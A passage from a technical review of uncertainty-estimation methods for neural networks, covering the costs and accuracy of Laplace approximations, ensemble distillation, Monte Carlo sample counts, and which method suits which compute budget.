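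The method also treats the queries and keys in attention layers as certain, so it ignores uncertainty about which tokens the model attends to. It treats the two branches of a residual connection as independent, which Li and colleagues themselves describe as a potentially harmful assumption. If both branches carry the same error with variance $v$, their sum has variance $4v$, but the method gives $2v$.

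They timed last-layer Laplace on a vision transformer for CIFAR-10. The MAP network took 3.73 milliseconds, their method 3.78, linearised Laplace 5.52 and sampling 188.7. The gap between their method and sampling looks inflated. Only the last layer changes between samples, so the earlier layers need to run just once. But if the test used 50 samples, as their other transformer experiments did, each sample took 3.77 milliseconds, about as long as running the entire network. They also did not time the harder case of uncertainty passing through many layers.

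Accuracy held up on images but fell on text. With a posterior over attention layers in the last two blocks of the vision transformer, accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of linearised Laplace's on five datasets. With GPT-2, a small language model, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 41.6% on judging whether two sentences mean the same, and from 63.0% to 50.0% on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The log losses were 0.706 and 0.694, close to that of a 50:50 guess, so the accumulated variance was probably too large for the predictions to be informative.

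The calibration gains on images come partly from tuning. Li and colleagues multiply their variance by a factor chosen on validation data. When only the last layer is treated as uncertain, their method and linearised Laplace should give nearly the same Gaussian, yet the calibration errors on CIFAR-10 were 0.7% and 3.3%, respectively. The tuned factor is the most likely reason for the difference.

### Distilling many networks into one

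Distillation trains a single network, the student, to copy the averaged prediction $\bar p$ of many. The student's predictions $q$ minimise

$$-\sum_c \bar p(c\mid x)\log q(c\mid x)$$

over a set of inputs, which need no labels. Afterwards each prediction takes one pass, and the user can delete the original networks. Daxberger and colleagues mention distillation as one of the further approximations that Monte Carlo methods often need because of their cost.

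Distillation adds to the compute needed for fitting, because the user must first build the ensemble or run the sampler, then compute its predictions on the distillation inputs and train the student. With 30 networks and 50,000 inputs, the predictions take 1.5 million forward passes, about as much compute as ten epochs of training.

The student also loses the disagreement between the networks, because it learns only their average prediction (0.71 for networks A, B and C). Like any single network, it therefore has trouble with joint predictions and with choosing which examples to label. A student that outputs a distribution over class probabilities could keep the disagreement on each input, but not how errors on different inputs are correlated.

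The student's uncertainty also depends on the inputs used for distillation. Networks that fit the training set closely mostly agree on it, so a student trained only on those images gets few examples of uncertainty. It may then be confident on unfamiliar inputs where the original networks would have disagreed.

### Using fewer samples

The simplest way to reduce computation is to average fewer networks. If the probabilities from individual samples have standard deviation $s$, the average of $S$ independent samples has a standard error of $s/\sqrt S$. For networks A, B and C, $s$ is 0.36, so the error is about 0.11 with ten samples and 0.04 with 100. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,300 samples.

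The expected log loss suffers less. If the class probability is $p$ and the averages are correct, sampling noise adds about

$$\frac{s^2}{2S\,p(1-p)}$$

In the example, this is 0.03 nats with ten samples and 0.003 with 100. Most inputs have much less disagreement. Ten or 20 samples, which Daxberger and colleagues call standard practice, can therefore give good average scores even though some individual probabilities stay quite noisy. That noise matters when a decision depends on a threshold or on ranking inputs by disagreement.

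Samples from a Monte Carlo chain also share much of their information. Sommer and colleagues aim for an effective sample size of about 10%, which makes 1,000 samples worth roughly 100 independent ones. Keeping only every tenth sample then cuts storage and prediction compute tenfold and should lose little information. Adding chains has diminishing returns too. In experiments by Kobialka and colleagues, most of the improvement came from the first 10 to 20 chains.

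### Which budget favours which method

Someone who has only a downloaded network and cannot retrain it can use temperature scaling or last-layer Laplace. Temperature scaling needs some labelled examples. Laplace does not need labels in classification, because the Gauss-Newton curvature depends only on the inputs and the predicted probabilities, and the marginal-likelihood rule for the prior precision uses only that curvature and the trained weights. The user does need inputs similar to the training data, and has to scale the curvature up to the size of the original training set. Without labels, however, the user cannot check whether the resulting confidence is reliable, and the marginal-likelihood rule has sometimes given a poor prior precision.

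SWAG requires the training data and enough compute for some extra epochs. It suits models that make relatively few predictions or make them overnight in large batches. A sampler started from the same network suits similar uses, but is easiest to justify for small networks, where even thousands of passes take little time.

A deep ensemble makes sense for a heavily used model when there is enough compute for several training runs, since many applications can accommodate five forward passes per prediction. Running the members in parallel on separate processors keeps the delay close to that of one network, but the total computation is still five times as large. If that is too much, the alternatives are last-layer Laplace, which adds little computation for either fitting or prediction, and a distilled ensemble, which needs little computation per prediction but much more for training.

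For a large fine-tuned language model, the choice of method usually depends on how much computation each answer takes. Scaling by a single temperature adds almost none, while averaging over ten sampled adapters takes ten times as much. The extra passes are easier to justify when choosing which examples to label, because the model then scores a limited pool of candidates and each label may cost more than the computation.
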